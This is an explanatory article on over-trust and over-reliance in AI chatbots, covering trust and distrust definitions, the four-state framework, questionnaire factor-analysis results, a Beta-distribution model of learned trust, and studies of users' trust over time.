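# Over-trust in AI after mostly good experiences, and reliance on it for tasks it does badly

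## What is over-trust in an AI system?

Over-trust in an AI system is trust that goes beyond what the system can reliably do at a given task. Before chatbots existed, engineers and psychologists had already studied over-trust in pilots, ships' crews and factory operators, some of whom left automatic systems in charge when those systems were failing. Chatbots complicate the problem because a single chatbot will attempt nearly anything a user types in, but does some tasks much better than others. A person can therefore have excellent reasons for trusting it and still trust it too much on tasks it does badly.

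*To Trust or Distrust AI*, by Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), gives an example of how this might happen. A person repeatedly asks a chatbot for poems and gets excellent ones, so they conclude that the chatbot is competent and come to trust it. Later they ask the same chatbot for scientific literature and accept its references without checking them. Their trust was reasonable for poems but not for references, at least with the chatbots of the time, which sometimes made up entire quotations and references, as Peters and Visser (2023) noted in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*.

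The person in this example is hypothetical. Scharowski and colleagues call the example "simplified" and offer it while discussing an experiment on how well a common questionnaire measures trust in AI. In that experiment, 1,485 people in the United States each watched two recorded videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, and filled in the questionnaire after each. The chatbot answered basic questions correctly in one version (a mouse is smaller than an elephant) and wrongly in the other (the sky is brown). No participant asked for a poem or a reference, or used a system long enough to build up a history with it, so evidence for the example has to come from elsewhere.

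### The terms

The usual definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on people who work with automatic machinery. The review defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. A driver who leaves a car with a mechanic trusts the mechanic in this sense. The driver wants working brakes, cannot inspect them, and will suffer if the work is bad.

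The poems don't fit the condition about vulnerability very well, because a reader can judge a poem on the spot and a bad one does almost no harm. (When Scharowski and colleagues asked participants to rate how risky each video seemed, from 0 to 100, the chatbot that answered correctly averaged about 8.) A reference is harder to judge, because its author, title and journal may all look right, and the user has to look for the work to learn whether it exists. So the user in the example forms an attitude from the poems and then acts on it with references, where more is at stake and errors are harder to see.

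Trustworthiness is whatever about a system justifies trusting it for a given task. A bathroom scale accurate to half a kilogram is trustworthy for weighing a person but not a letter. Users have only an estimate of a system's trustworthiness, called perceived trustworthiness, which can be wrong. Lee and See list three things on which people can base this estimate: performance (what the machine does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its makers built it). A run of good poems is evidence about performance on one task, but it gives the user little idea of process. A user who knew that the chatbot can write convincing text without getting the facts right might have been more careful with the references.

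Distrust is more than a lack of trust. *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development* (Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie, 2006), a review of research on trust between people, describes trust as confident positive expectations about someone's conduct and distrust as confident negative ones. A person may have no particular trust in a stranger without distrusting them, but a customer whom a trader has short-changed twice distrusts the trader and counts the change. Lee and See use "distrust" for any trust that falls short of what a machine can do. Under-trust is a better name for this, because a person can trust a machine too little without being wary of it.

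Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is something a person does, such as taking the detour a satnav proposes. Lee and See connect the two in a sequence borrowed from social psychology: beliefs feed an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act if circumstances allow. Because circumstances also affect what people do, trust and reliance don't always match. A plant operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. A student with an hour left before a deadline may paste in a chatbot's references while half expecting some of them to be false. Researchers mostly use questionnaires to measure trust, but they can measure reliance by observing how often people change an answer after seeing the AI's recommendation.

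Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's trustworthiness. Someone who plans a picnic around tomorrow's weather forecast, but books nothing based on the forecast for two weeks ahead, has well-calibrated trust in the forecaster. This person trusts the two forecasts differently. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for the degree to which people trust a system's separate functions rather than the system as a whole.

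Specificity matters for chatbots because their quality can vary widely between tasks. Suppose that a chatbot produces a good poem nine times in ten and a correct reference four times in ten. A user who expects it to succeed nine times in ten at everything will be right about poems but will trust its references far too much. Expecting four in ten would be right for references but too low for poems, and any level in between would be wrong for both. The user can be well calibrated only by setting a separate level of trust for each task.

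A householder who believes that a smoke alarm will also detect carbon monoxide over-trusts the alarm, however well it detects smoke. Over-reliance is acting on a system's output where the output is wrong or the system is not competent. The same householder over-relies on the alarm if they get a headache beside an old boiler and stay put because the alarm is silent. Lee and See describe a larger case, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

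Writers on AI do not always distinguish over-trust, which is an attitude, from over-reliance, which is an act. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) uses "overtrust" for when a person relies on a system and should not have. But either can occur without the other. The student with the deadline over-relies without over-trusting. A user who would believe any reference the chatbot gave, but never asks for one, over-trusts it and comes to no harm.

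### One user in four states

Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998), in *Trust and Distrust*, proposed a framework in which a person can trust and distrust the same partner at the same time. Trust runs from low to high, distrust runs from low to high, and the two together give four combinations. Scharowski and colleagues adapt the scheme to AI, and take their chatbot user through all four. (Researchers dispute whether trust and distrust really are separate attitudes, but the four states are useful as descriptions either way.)

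At first contact the user has low trust and low distrust, because they have no experience to support either. *Swift Trust and Distrust in Strategic Partnering Relationships* (Adler, 2007), which applied the 1998 framework to business contracts, compares this state to casual acquaintance. This state may be rarer with chatbots than the example suggests. Lewicki and colleagues point out that any prior information, including reputation, can move a person away from this starting point, and someone who has read a news story about chatbots inventing references has a reason for distrust before ever using one.

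A user who asks a chatbot only for poems, and gets good ones, ends up with high trust and low distrust. Following the 1998 framework, Scharowski and colleagues say that people in this state often disregard contrary evidence or consider it unimportant. This trust is warranted for poems, but they say the user might over-rely on the chatbot for other tasks, such as finding accurate scientific literature.

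The framework also suggests why the user would try a new task. When two people have high trust and low distrust in each other, Lewicki and colleagues expect their relationship to expand into new areas, because both have found it rewarding and want more from it. Adler's list for this state includes new initiatives and the pursuit of opportunities. A satisfied user who moves on from poems to references behaves much like a satisfied business partner. But unlike a business partner, who can decline work outside their competence, a chatbot may well return a list of references that looks fine.

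Suppose instead that the user first asked for references, and the references were bad. The user now has low trust and high distrust, and so avoids the chatbot or double-checks everything it produces. That is the right attitude toward its references, but the user may never find out that it writes good poems, and so uses it too little. This error is the opposite of over-trust but has the same cause, because in both cases the user judges the whole chatbot by one task.

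The last state, high trust together with high distrust, comes from mixed experience. A user who has seen a chatbot write good poems and give bad references lets it write poems but always double-checks its references. Adler calls this "trust but verify". Trust and distrust can coexist because trust in the same partner can vary by task. Lewicki and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts their spouse with the children but not with the sports car, because the spouse has shown little skill with a manual gearbox. They say that if someone asks whether you trust a person, the proper reply is "to do what?" They also cite an ethnographic study of Italian journalists, who cultivated politicians as sources but verified what the politicians told them before printing it.

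The borders between the states are not very sharp. To illustrate high trust with low distrust, Lewicki and colleagues describe a farmer's roadside stand where customers pay on their honour. But the farmer has also locked the cash box, bolted it to the stand, and put out only a little produce, which looks like a fair amount of distrust.

### Why the checking user does best

Scharowski and colleagues judge that the last state "seems to be the most preferable" because it is the only one in which the user's attitudes are calibrated. The user with mixed experience trusts the chatbot for what it does well and distrusts it for what it does badly. The newcomer has no basis for a judgement, the poetry lover doesn't distrust the chatbot where they should, and the disappointed researcher doesn't trust it where they should.

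Visser and colleagues explain why just trusting the chatbot less is a poor remedy for the poetry lover. Less trust makes over-reliance less likely, but it also reduces reliance where relying would have been correct. In the invented figures above, the user who drops from nine to four stops believing bad references but also gives up good poems. According to Visser and colleagues, the user needs to be able to identify reasons not to rely, so that reliance stops when, and only when, it would be a mistake. This takes vigilance, which is part of distrust, so Peters and Visser recommend a healthy amount of distrust alongside sufficient trust.

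Distrust does have drawbacks. In Adler's study, about fifty student teams worked through a simulated outsourcing deal under the four conditions, and teams that distrusted each other competed more and thought less of their relationship. Some of this should not matter to a chatbot user, who can check every reference without damaging a working relationship. But checking still takes time, and someone who must look up each reference by hand may reasonably question how much the chatbot has helped.

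A more serious limit is that users can reach the preferred state only if they have learned, from experience or from someone else, where the system is weak. The user who checks references has seen bad ones, but that experience gives no direct guidance on a third task, such as a question about tax law, where the user may again have no grounds for trust or distrust. People use chatbots for so many tasks that there will always be another like this.

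### The links in the account

The story of the poetry lover moves quickly, and it is easy to accept whole. It is in fact a chain of separate claims:

1. Good results raise trust. The user sees the chatbot succeed repeatedly and trusts it more as a result. This would fail if trust depended mainly on other things, such as the user's temperament or the chatbot's reputation.
2. Contrary evidence counts for little. Once trust is high, the user overlooks errors or waves them away. Strictly, the user can accept a first bad reference without this link, since someone who has seen only good poems has nothing to wave away. The link is needed to explain why over-trust lasts. It would fail if people who noticed an error punished it harshly.
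3. Trust carries over. The user treats success with poems as a reason to expect success with references. This would fail if people judged an AI system task by task, as the spouse with the sports car does.
4. The new task is one that the system does badly. Otherwise the extra trust does no damage. This claim is about the chatbot and not about its user, so it can be true of one system and false of its successor.

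The account also assumes that a user who trusts the references will rely on them. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", and a user who trusts a reference may still check it because a supervisor insists.

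## Are trust and distrust two attitudes or one?

In the 1998 framework of Lewicki, McAllister and Bies, a user who lets a chatbot write poems but double-checks its references has high trust and high distrust at the same time. Some researchers doubt that this combination exists, because they regard distrust as only a low level of trust.

### Three views

Most research on automation and AI puts trust and distrust at opposite ends of one scale, so that a person who loses trust moves toward distrust. The standard source for this view is Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995). *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor that party. Because willingness comes in degrees, one scale seems enough to measure it.

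Schoorman, Mayer and Davis later defended this view against two theorists who had called trust and distrust separate constructs and also opposites. They replied that if trust and distrust are opposites, there is "little added value" in separating them. They also complained that people who claimed to measure distrust had merely reversed questions about trust. *Distrust in (X)AI* (Scharowski and Perrig, 2023) describes both objections.

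A single scale from distrust to trust can also describe someone who trusts a spouse with the children but not with the sports car, because the spouse can score high for one task and low for the other. The same applies to someone who trusts an AI with poems but not with references. Only a person who both trusts and distrusts the same partner for the same task would show that one scale is not enough.

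A less common view keeps the single scale but treats its middle as a distinct state, suspicion. Peters (2025), in *Healthy Distrust in the Context of Artificial Intelligence*, takes this view from work by Basel and Brühl. It fits a used-car buyer who neither believes nor disbelieves the seller and asks for the service record. The buyer is withholding judgement and looking for evidence, rather than moderately trusting the seller. A careful chatbot user does roughly the same with a reference the chatbot provides.

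Verhoest, Latusek and colleagues, in *Trust and distrust in public governance settings*, list a similar view, in which neutral ground lies between trust and distrust. But it is awkward to put neutral and suspicious people at the same point on a scale, because a neutral person may never have thought about the matter, while a suspicious one is thinking hard about it. According to Peters, Basel and Brühl themselves prefer two dimensions. *Advancing Theoretical Integration of Distrust* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), a review of studies published from 1998 to 2024, distinguishes suspicion from distrust.

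The best argument for two separate attitudes is that expecting no help is different from expecting harm. Someone can expect neither help nor harm, or both. Scharowski and Perrig mention smokers who are trying to quit and have both positive and negative feelings about cigarettes, which is closer to an example of expecting both than the spouse or the sports car.

Supporters add that the two attitudes feel different and have different functions. Trust goes with hope and confidence, distrust with fear and scepticism. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that both help people manage uncertainty: trust by letting them disregard bad outcomes, and distrust by making them consider those outcomes and take precautions. Scharowski and colleagues also cite brain-imaging studies that link trust to areas involved in reward and prediction, and distrust to areas involved in intense emotion and fear of loss.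 The brain-imaging argument is weaker than it seems, because separate biological systems can respond to opposite ends of a single scale, as different nerve endings do when they detect warmth and cold.

Visser and colleagues favour treating trust and distrust as two dimensions, but concede that few researchers have tested this idea and that much of the work on it repeats common-sense assumptions.

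### The questionnaire study

For their test, Scharowski and colleagues used the field's most popular trust questionnaire, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate its twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven are favourable, such as "I am confident in the system", and five are unfavourable, such as "I am wary of the system". Jian and colleagues found that trust and distrust correlated at about −.95, where −1 would make them exact opposites, and concluded that the questionnaire measured one thing. Researchers who follow them reverse the five unfavourable ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all twelve into a single trust score.

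Each of the 1,485 participants saw the chatbot and the self-driving car, one working and the other failing. The failing car approached a crosswalk, apparently without slowing for a pedestrian, while the working car drove safely through a city. The participants completed 2,970 questionnaires in total.

Scharowski and colleagues then used confirmatory factor analysis, a method that treats answers to questions as effects of a few underlying attitudes, or factors. In the one-factor model, a single attitude produces all twelve answers. In the two-factor model, one attitude produces the answers to the favourable statements and another the answers to the unfavourable ones. The two attitudes can correlate to any degree. Each model implies a pattern of correlations among the twelve answers, and the researchers check how closely that pattern matches the one in the data.

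| Measure of fit | Target | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | .95 or higher | .887 | .952 |
| RMSEA | below .06 | .157 | .103 |
| SRMR | .08 or lower | .085 | .051 |

The CFI (comparative fit index) compares a model with a baseline in which the twelve answers are unrelated. A score of 0 means the model fits no better than the baseline, and 1 means it fits perfectly, so the one-factor model removes about 89 percent of the baseline's misfit and the two-factor model about 95 percent. The RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) estimates how much misfit remains without using a baseline, allowing for sample size and model complexity, and lower is better. The SRMR (standardised root mean square residual) is the typical gap between the correlations a model implies and those in the data.

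The two-factor model, which treats trust and distrust as separate attitudes, fits the answers better than the one-factor model on all three measures. The improvement is considerable for a model with only one extra number to adjust, the correlation between the two attitudes. But the two-factor model still doesn't fit very well, because it only just reaches the CFI target and its RMSEA of .103 is well above the limit that Scharowski and colleagues set.

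The questionnaire may be part of the problem. One of its seven trust statements is "I am familiar with the system", but people can be very familiar with a system they distrust. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tested the same twelve statements in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* and found that the familiarity statement correlated only weakly with the rest.

Scharowski and colleagues also averaged the trust and distrust statements separately and found that the two scores correlated at −.70. At that level, trust accounts for about half of the variation in distrust, compared with about 90 percent at −.95. The two correlations are only loosely comparable, because Jian and colleagues built their questionnaire by grouping words that people link to trust in machines, whereas Scharowski and colleagues' participants rated particular systems. The −.70 also combines ratings of working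 and failing systems. Because failure lowers trust and raises distrust, combining the ratings pushes the correlation toward −1. The published figures imply a correlation of about −.5 among people who saw the same kind of video.

The averages fit a single scale better. Trust in the chatbot was 4.57 when it answered correctly and 2.00 when it failed, while distrust was 2.31 and 4.81. For the car, trust went from 4.10 to 2.06 and distrust from 2.90 to 4.95. In both cases, distrust rose about as much as trust fell. An experience that raised both, or raised one and left the other unchanged, would be stronger evidence for two attitudes, but the study didn't include one. A video in which the chatbot wrote a good poem and then invented a reference would have been a better test.

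Participants also reported their feelings. Positive feelings correlated at .41 with trust but only −.17 with distrust, and negative feelings correlated at .46 with distrust but −.32 with trust. If distrust were just the opposite of trust, the two correlations in each pair would be equal in size and opposite in sign. Scharowski and colleagues take the difference in size as further evidence that trust and distrust are separate attitudes.

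### The wording of the questions

The second factor could also come from the questionnaire's wording, an explanation Scharowski and Perrig set out two years before the full study. All the trust statements are favourable and all the distrust statements are unfavourable. People respond differently to favourable and unfavourable wording, whatever the subject, and that alone can produce two factors even if the statements measure a single attitude.

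This can happen in several ways. A careless respondent who marks 4 or 5 all the way down agrees equally with "reliable" and "deceptive". According to research that Scharowski and Perrig cite, one careless respondent in ten can be enough. A careful respondent may not read a word such as "underhanded" as the opposite the researchers intended. And someone with no strong opinion may reasonably give middling answers to both kinds of statement. The study included attention checks, which help with carelessness but not the other two problems.

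The System Usability Scale, a common questionnaire about how easy a product is to use, also splits into favourable and unfavourable factors. Lewis and Sauro recommended treating it as one scale anyway, because there was no theoretical reason to think that usability and its opposite were separate things.

Scharowski and colleagues accept that wording could explain their result. They reply that trust differs from usability because there is a theoretical case for separating trust from distrust, and that theory, not statistics, has to settle how many attitudes there are. This is reasonable, but it means that the better fit of the two-factor model gives the theory little support, because reading the second factor as distrust depends on the theory. Visser and colleagues have already conceded that the theory has had little testing.

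The objection also applies to the results on feelings. A person who tends to give high ratings to everything will report more trust, more distrust and more of every feeling. That habit would strengthen the positive correlations and weaken the negative ones, which is the pattern Scharowski and colleagues found.

### Other questionnaires

McGrath and colleagues got similar statistics from the same twelve statements but recommended keeping a single score, which Scharowski and colleagues strongly advise against. They gave people short written scenarios about AI systems such as a shopping assistant and a self-driving car. Two factors again fitted reasonably well, with a CFI of .96 and an RMSEA of .09, but they could not rule out an effect of wording or a broader trust attitude behind both factors. They kept the single score because answers to all twelve statements were highly consistent with one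 another.

McGrath and colleagues also made a three-statement version that keeps only "confident", "reliable" and "can trust". It predicted people's stated intention to use an assistant about as well as the full questionnaire did, so the distrust statements seem to add little for that purpose. They might matter more for predicting whether people check what an assistant tells them, which the scenarios did not test.

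Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, wrote new questions and also measured behaviour. Their 385 participants in the United Kingdom read a patient's case and chose between emergency care, an ordinary appointment and self-care. They then saw advice from an AI model and chose again. Two factors, trust and distrust, fitted the answers better than one, but they correlated at −.84, which is closer to a single scale than in the earlier study. The RMSEA was .07, within the limit of .08 that Kopka and colleagues used but above the limit of .06 that Scharowski and colleagues used.

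Among the 146 people whose first choice differed from the advice, switching to the advised choice correlated at .35 with trust and −.19 with distrust. Scharowski and colleagues had suggested testing whether high distrust predicts reliance better than low trust does. It did not here, although with so few people the difference could be chance. The wording problem also remains, because one trust statement is about feeling comfortable following the advice and one distrust statement is about feeling uncomfortable following it.

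A better test would use distrust questions that are not reversed trust questions. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, a survey of 923 people, comes close. Its distrust factor consists of two statements, that AI can intentionally do bad things and that it can intentionally give wrong advice. Neither is the reverse of a trust statement in the survey. But two statements this similar would probably form a separate factor whatever they were about. They also cover only intentional harm, and a chatbot can invent a reference without intending any.

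Trust may have more than two dimensions. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) presents a questionnaire with four factors: affective trust, trust in competence, perceived benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) compared the questionnaire of Jian and colleagues with one based on Lee and See's division of trust into performance, process and purpose. They found separate trust and distrust factors in the Jian questionnaire, but the two questionnaires were only weakly related. Researchers who use different questionnaires may therefore be measuring different things when they report "trust".

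On this evidence, trust and distrust are closely and negatively related, and a two-factor model usually fits better than a one-factor model. Nobody has yet shown that the second factor is a separate attitude rather than an effect of question wording.

### What depends on the answer

A single trust score can be the same for people with different attitudes. Suppose two people both give a middling rating to their trust in a chatbot's references. One has never asked for a reference and has no opinion. The other has checked forty, found ten false, and now looks up every one. Scharowski and colleagues make the same point about low scores, which may reflect real distrust or only a lack of knowledge.

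The problem also arises at the top of the scale, where over-trust is found. A user who has never come across a reason to doubt the chatbot may give it the same high score as one who has weighed several such reasons and decided to trust it anyway. A separate distrust score would tell them apart if the second user were still a little wary, but it might not if that user had looked into the doubts and dismissed them all.

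Over-trust makes sense on either view. If trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale, a person who over-trusts a chatbot's references is too far toward the trusting end for that task. If they are two attitudes, the person has too much trust, too little distrust, or both. The choice between these views matters more for remedies, because encouraging distrust differs from reducing trust only if the two are separate.

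Whether trust and distrust are one attitude or two also affects how to read the evidence on how trust grows and falls. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that only 6 percent of papers on human–AI interaction measure and report distrust. In the rest, a drop in trust after an error could mean that people have become wary of the system, or only that they expect less from it.

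## How do good results build trust?

The poetry lover starts with little trust in the chatbot and gains more with each good poem. Psychologists studied this kind of learning decades before chatbots, often by asking people to run simulated factories.

### Experiments with simulated plants

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. The plant had three automatic controllers, and the operators could let each one run or do its job by hand. They also rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

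Faults lowered trust, but the full effect of a fault took several trials to appear. Lee and See, whose review draws on these experiments, add that trust recovered gradually after a brief fault, but kept falling during a lasting one until the operators understood it and learned to work around it. Trust in a machine is therefore somewhat slow to change, because it reflects past results as well as the latest one.

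An operator who trusts a controller may still switch it off if they trust themselves more. Lee found that trust, self-confidence and each person's leaning toward manual or automatic control together accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 percent of the variation in how much people used the controllers.

Use also affects trust. An operator who leaves a controller on can see it work and come to trust it more, while one who switches it off learns nothing more about it. Lee and See point out that two people whose trust differs only slightly at the start can end up far apart as a result. The trusting operator may also check the controller less often, so trust can keep growing even if the controller occasionally fails.

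A chatbot is easier to observe than a pump controller, since its user can read an answer without acting on it. But the user often can't tell from reading an answer whether it is right.

### Sources of trust other than use

Experience with a system is only one source of trust in it. *Trust in automation: Integrating empirical evidence on factors that influence trust* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015) reviews 101 papers and sorts the findings into three layers of trust. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as how busy the person is. Learned trust is based on what the person knows about the particular system from using it or hearing about it.

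Someone who likes every new gadget may trust a chatbot before using it, trust it a little more on a hectic afternoon, and trust it more again after it has written forty good poems. Only the last increase in trust is learned from use. Lee and See report that, in research on trust between people, a general tendency to trust matters most when a situation is ambiguous and less as a relationship progresses.

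### A mathematical model of learned trust

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe learned trust with two running totals, *a* for good experiences and *b* for bad ones. Trust is the good share of the whole, *a*/(*a* + *b*), so it always lies between 0 and 1. Each success adds to *a* and each failure adds to *b*, and a failure may add more than a success does. (Strictly, *a* and *b* define a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each level of trust is, and *a*/(*a* + *b*) is the average of that curve.)

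Suppose a user starts with *a* = *b* = 1, which gives a trust of .50, and each success adds 1 to *a*. After 40 good poems, *a* is 41 and *b* is still 1, so trust is 41/42, or .98. A bad poem then raises *b* to 2, and trust falls to 41/43, or .95. If failures weigh five times as much as successes, the bad poem raises *b* to 6 and trust falls to 41/47, or .87. The same bad poem has a much larger effect on someone who has seen only four good ones.

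| Record so far | Trust before the failure | After it, if failures weigh the same as successes | After it, if failures weigh five times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 successes | .98 | .95 | .87 |
| 4 successes | .83 | .71 | .45 |

The user with forty good poems hardly reacts to a bad one, because one failure in 41 attempts is weak evidence against a chatbot. This user has counted the bad poem in full, though an observer could mistake the small reaction for the disregard for contrary evidence that Scharowski and colleagues expect from people with high trust and low distrust. Giving up on the chatbot over one bad poem would be a mistake. With equal weights, the model's answer matches that of probability theory for a person who began by considering every success rate equally likely.

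It can therefore be rational for a user to lose only a little trust after one failure that follows a long good record, provided that the tasks are alike. Forty good poems are evidence about the next poem. This model can't be used to determine whether they are also evidence about a reference, because it combines the results of all tasks into a single record.

Trust does recover slowly from the failure. It returns to its earlier level after another 41 good poems if a failure counts as much as a success, or after 205 if it counts five times as much.

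Giving failures extra weight also leads to too little trust in the long run. If a system succeeds nine times in ten and successes and failures weigh the same, trust eventually settles at .90, which matches the system's success rate. If failures weigh five times as much, trust settles at .9/(.9 + .5), or .64.

According to the model, a person who sees every outcome, keeps doing the same task and gives failures at least as much weight as successes will end up trusting the system about the right amount or too little. Lasting over-trust must therefore come from something other than good results alone, such as failures the user never notices or a change of task. High initial trust can also cause over-trust, but only until experience outweighs it.

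### How well the model fits

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' pictures. The drones also raised alerts that were 70, 80 or 90 percent reliable, and the participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model's predictions were typically off by about .07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with .10 and .14 for two earlier models. Its predictions were helped by using each person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that.

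For most participants, the best-fitting weights were larger for failures than for successes. But the model fit some people poorly. Guo and Yang call one group "oscillators", because their trust swung widely, and another "disbelievers", because their trust stayed low whatever the drones did. Four of the 39 participants reported very low trust almost throughout, so good results seem to have built almost no trust among them.

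The drone task was also much simpler than using a chatbot. Participants learned at once whether an alert had been correct, the drones' ability never changed, and the experiment took about an hour. Chatbot users often never learn whether an answer was right. In terms of the model, a user who mistakes an invented reference for a real one adds it to *a*. Companies also keep replacing the AI models behind their chatbots, so a user's experience with last year's model is weaker evidence about this year's.

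The model also ignores the order of events. Forty successes and four failures produce the same totals whether the failures come first or last. Yet Lee and See cite evidence that trust holds up better when a system starts out reliable and then declines than when it starts out unreliable and then improves. If so, a user whose first few poems from the chatbot were excellent may trust it for longer than the model predicts.

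### Trust in chatbots over longer periods

Few researchers have followed chatbot users long enough to see how their trust develops. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute of technology three times over six months. Daily AI use rose from 52 to 96 percent of participants, and ChatGPT use rose from 86 to 100 percent.

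People can use a system more without trusting it more, so these figures are only indirect evidence about trust. Only 21 to 36 people answered each time, they were not all the same people, and the researchers ran no statistical tests.

These frequent users were not well calibrated either. On the hardest of four mathematics problems, 47.8 percent of the answers were correct, but participants' belief in their solutions was 34.6 percentage points higher.

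Trust changed less uniformly among students who were learning to use the programming assistant Copilot. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), 49.3 percent of the students said they trusted it more after trying it in a lecture, and 16.9 percent said they trusted it less. After they used it for a longer project, 48.6 percent of those whose trust had risen reported a further rise and 40.0 percent reported a fall. Across all the students, increases were more common after the lecture and decreases after the project. The project probably involved harder and more varied work than the lecture exercise, so the students may have learned more about what Copilot does badly.

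*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system over time, even though they recognised its flaws. One would expect this if the system was right often enough and the professionals could tell when it was wrong.

Surveys that question people only once also provide some evidence. Among university students in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), those who used ChatGPT more often trusted it more. Good results could have built that trust, but students who already trusted ChatGPT could also have used it more. Students who reported a better understanding of how language models work trusted ChatGPT less, so people who know more about a system don't always trust it more.

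These studies suggest that trust can rise early. They don't show that it keeps rising for months, and in the Copilot study trust fell for many students once they did more serious work.

### What users say their trust rests on

Users most often trace their trust to their own experience. In *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025) analysed 197,618 posts about generative AI from 39 Reddit forums, written between November 2022 and June 2025. Paid annotators, five to a post, labelled a sample of almost 3,000 posts, recording whether each expressed trust or distrust, and why. The researchers then used language models to label the rest.

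Trust appeared in 29 percent of the posts, distrust in 28 percent, both in 7 percent and neither in 36 percent. The balance shifted around the release of major new models, but neither attitude stayed dominant for long. Personal experience of using AI was the most common reason for both trust and distrust, much more common than media reports or friends' experiences. Posts that expressed trust were mostly about the AI's competence, and much less often about its good intentions or integrity. Posts that expressed distrust were mostly about unreliability and incompetence.

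Drexel University's *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?* gives somewhat different figures for the published version of the study. Of more than 230,000 posts, 31 percent expressed trust, 26 percent distrust, 41 percent neither and only 1 percent both. The last figure deserves little confidence in either version, because in the earlier one the language model was good at recognising plain trust and plain distrust but poor at recognising posts that expressed both. This matters because a user with high trust and high distrust, like the one who enjoys a chatbot's poems and checks its references, would write that kind of post.

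The Reddit study supports the idea that people learn trust from results, but less strongly than it seems to. The annotators chose each reason from a list of six that did not include the writer's temperament, so they could not record that someone trusts every new gadget. The study also didn't track the same people over time, so the balance between trust and distrust on Reddit could stay steady even if individual users changed a lot.

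Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 192 people, nearly all from Germany, Switzerland and Austria, about their experiences with chatbots. One participant put their trust at 90 to 95 percent because "I usually get very good answers". Only six participants expressed unrestricted trust of this sort, while more combined general confidence with some caution.

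Some people use a chatbot heavily without claiming to trust it. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) draws on diaries and long interviews with 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. One of them, a medical student given the name Sal, had asked a chatbot for investment advice and received a false figure. He laughed it off, saying, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

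Beacock and colleagues, most of whom worked for Google or a research firm called Gemic, conclude that users weigh what they gain from a chatbot against the harm an error would do them. They argue that feeling more capable explains continued use better than trust does. They may be right about use, but trust still matters. To decide whether to risk an error, Sal needs some idea of how likely one is, and that expectation is a large part of what other researchers mean by trust.

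### Does trust start low?

The poetry lover's story assumes that trust starts low and the chatbot has to earn it. Bonnie Muir, one of the first psychologists to study trust in machines, proposed a similar sequence in the 1980s: people first find a machine predictable, then dependable, and only later develop faith in it, a general confidence that they can rely on it.

Muir's later work suggested the opposite order. Lee and See report that when she and Neville Moray tested operators in a simulated plant in 1996, faith mattered early on, followed by dependability and then predictability. The operators had read a description of what the automation was for, which gave them a reason to trust it before they had seen it do anything. However, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the experiment with undergraduates and found that dependability, not faith,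 best predicted overall trust, so neither order seems to be a general rule.

Several findings suggest that many people begin with a good deal of trust. In the drone data, the typical starting value of *a* was higher than that of *b*, so participants already leaned toward trust when the main trials began. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people relied heavily on chatbots from the first few questions and relied on them less only when they saw evidence of errors. Beacock and colleagues dispute Muir's stages because their participants described a surge of enthusiasm at the beginning instead of a slow build-up of trust. However, they recruited only daily users, which would have excluded anyone who had tried a chatbot and disliked it.

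Other people start out wary. One participant in the survey by Ryser and colleagues was "very skeptical from the beginning", while another had once believed, "almost naively", that the chatbot would probably answer everything correctly.

How trust changes with use may depend on how much people trust the AI at the start. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), a study of people writing with a language model, trust mostly stayed the same during a session and rose mainly among those who started with low trust. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested several designs for an AI system that helps people make decisions. After using the system, people with high initial trust tended to trust it less, while those with medium initial trust tended to trust it more.

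Some of this change would happen even if use didn't correct people's first impressions. A person who gives an unusually high or low rating the first time will tend to give a more ordinary one the second time, without any change in attitude.

Guo and Yang's model can easily represent high initial trust with different starting values. *TIP* (2023), a later model for teams of people and robots, treats these values as experience from before a person first uses the system. It also lets a person adjust their trust in a robot after learning how much a teammate trusts it. Friends who praise a chatbot could have a similar effect.

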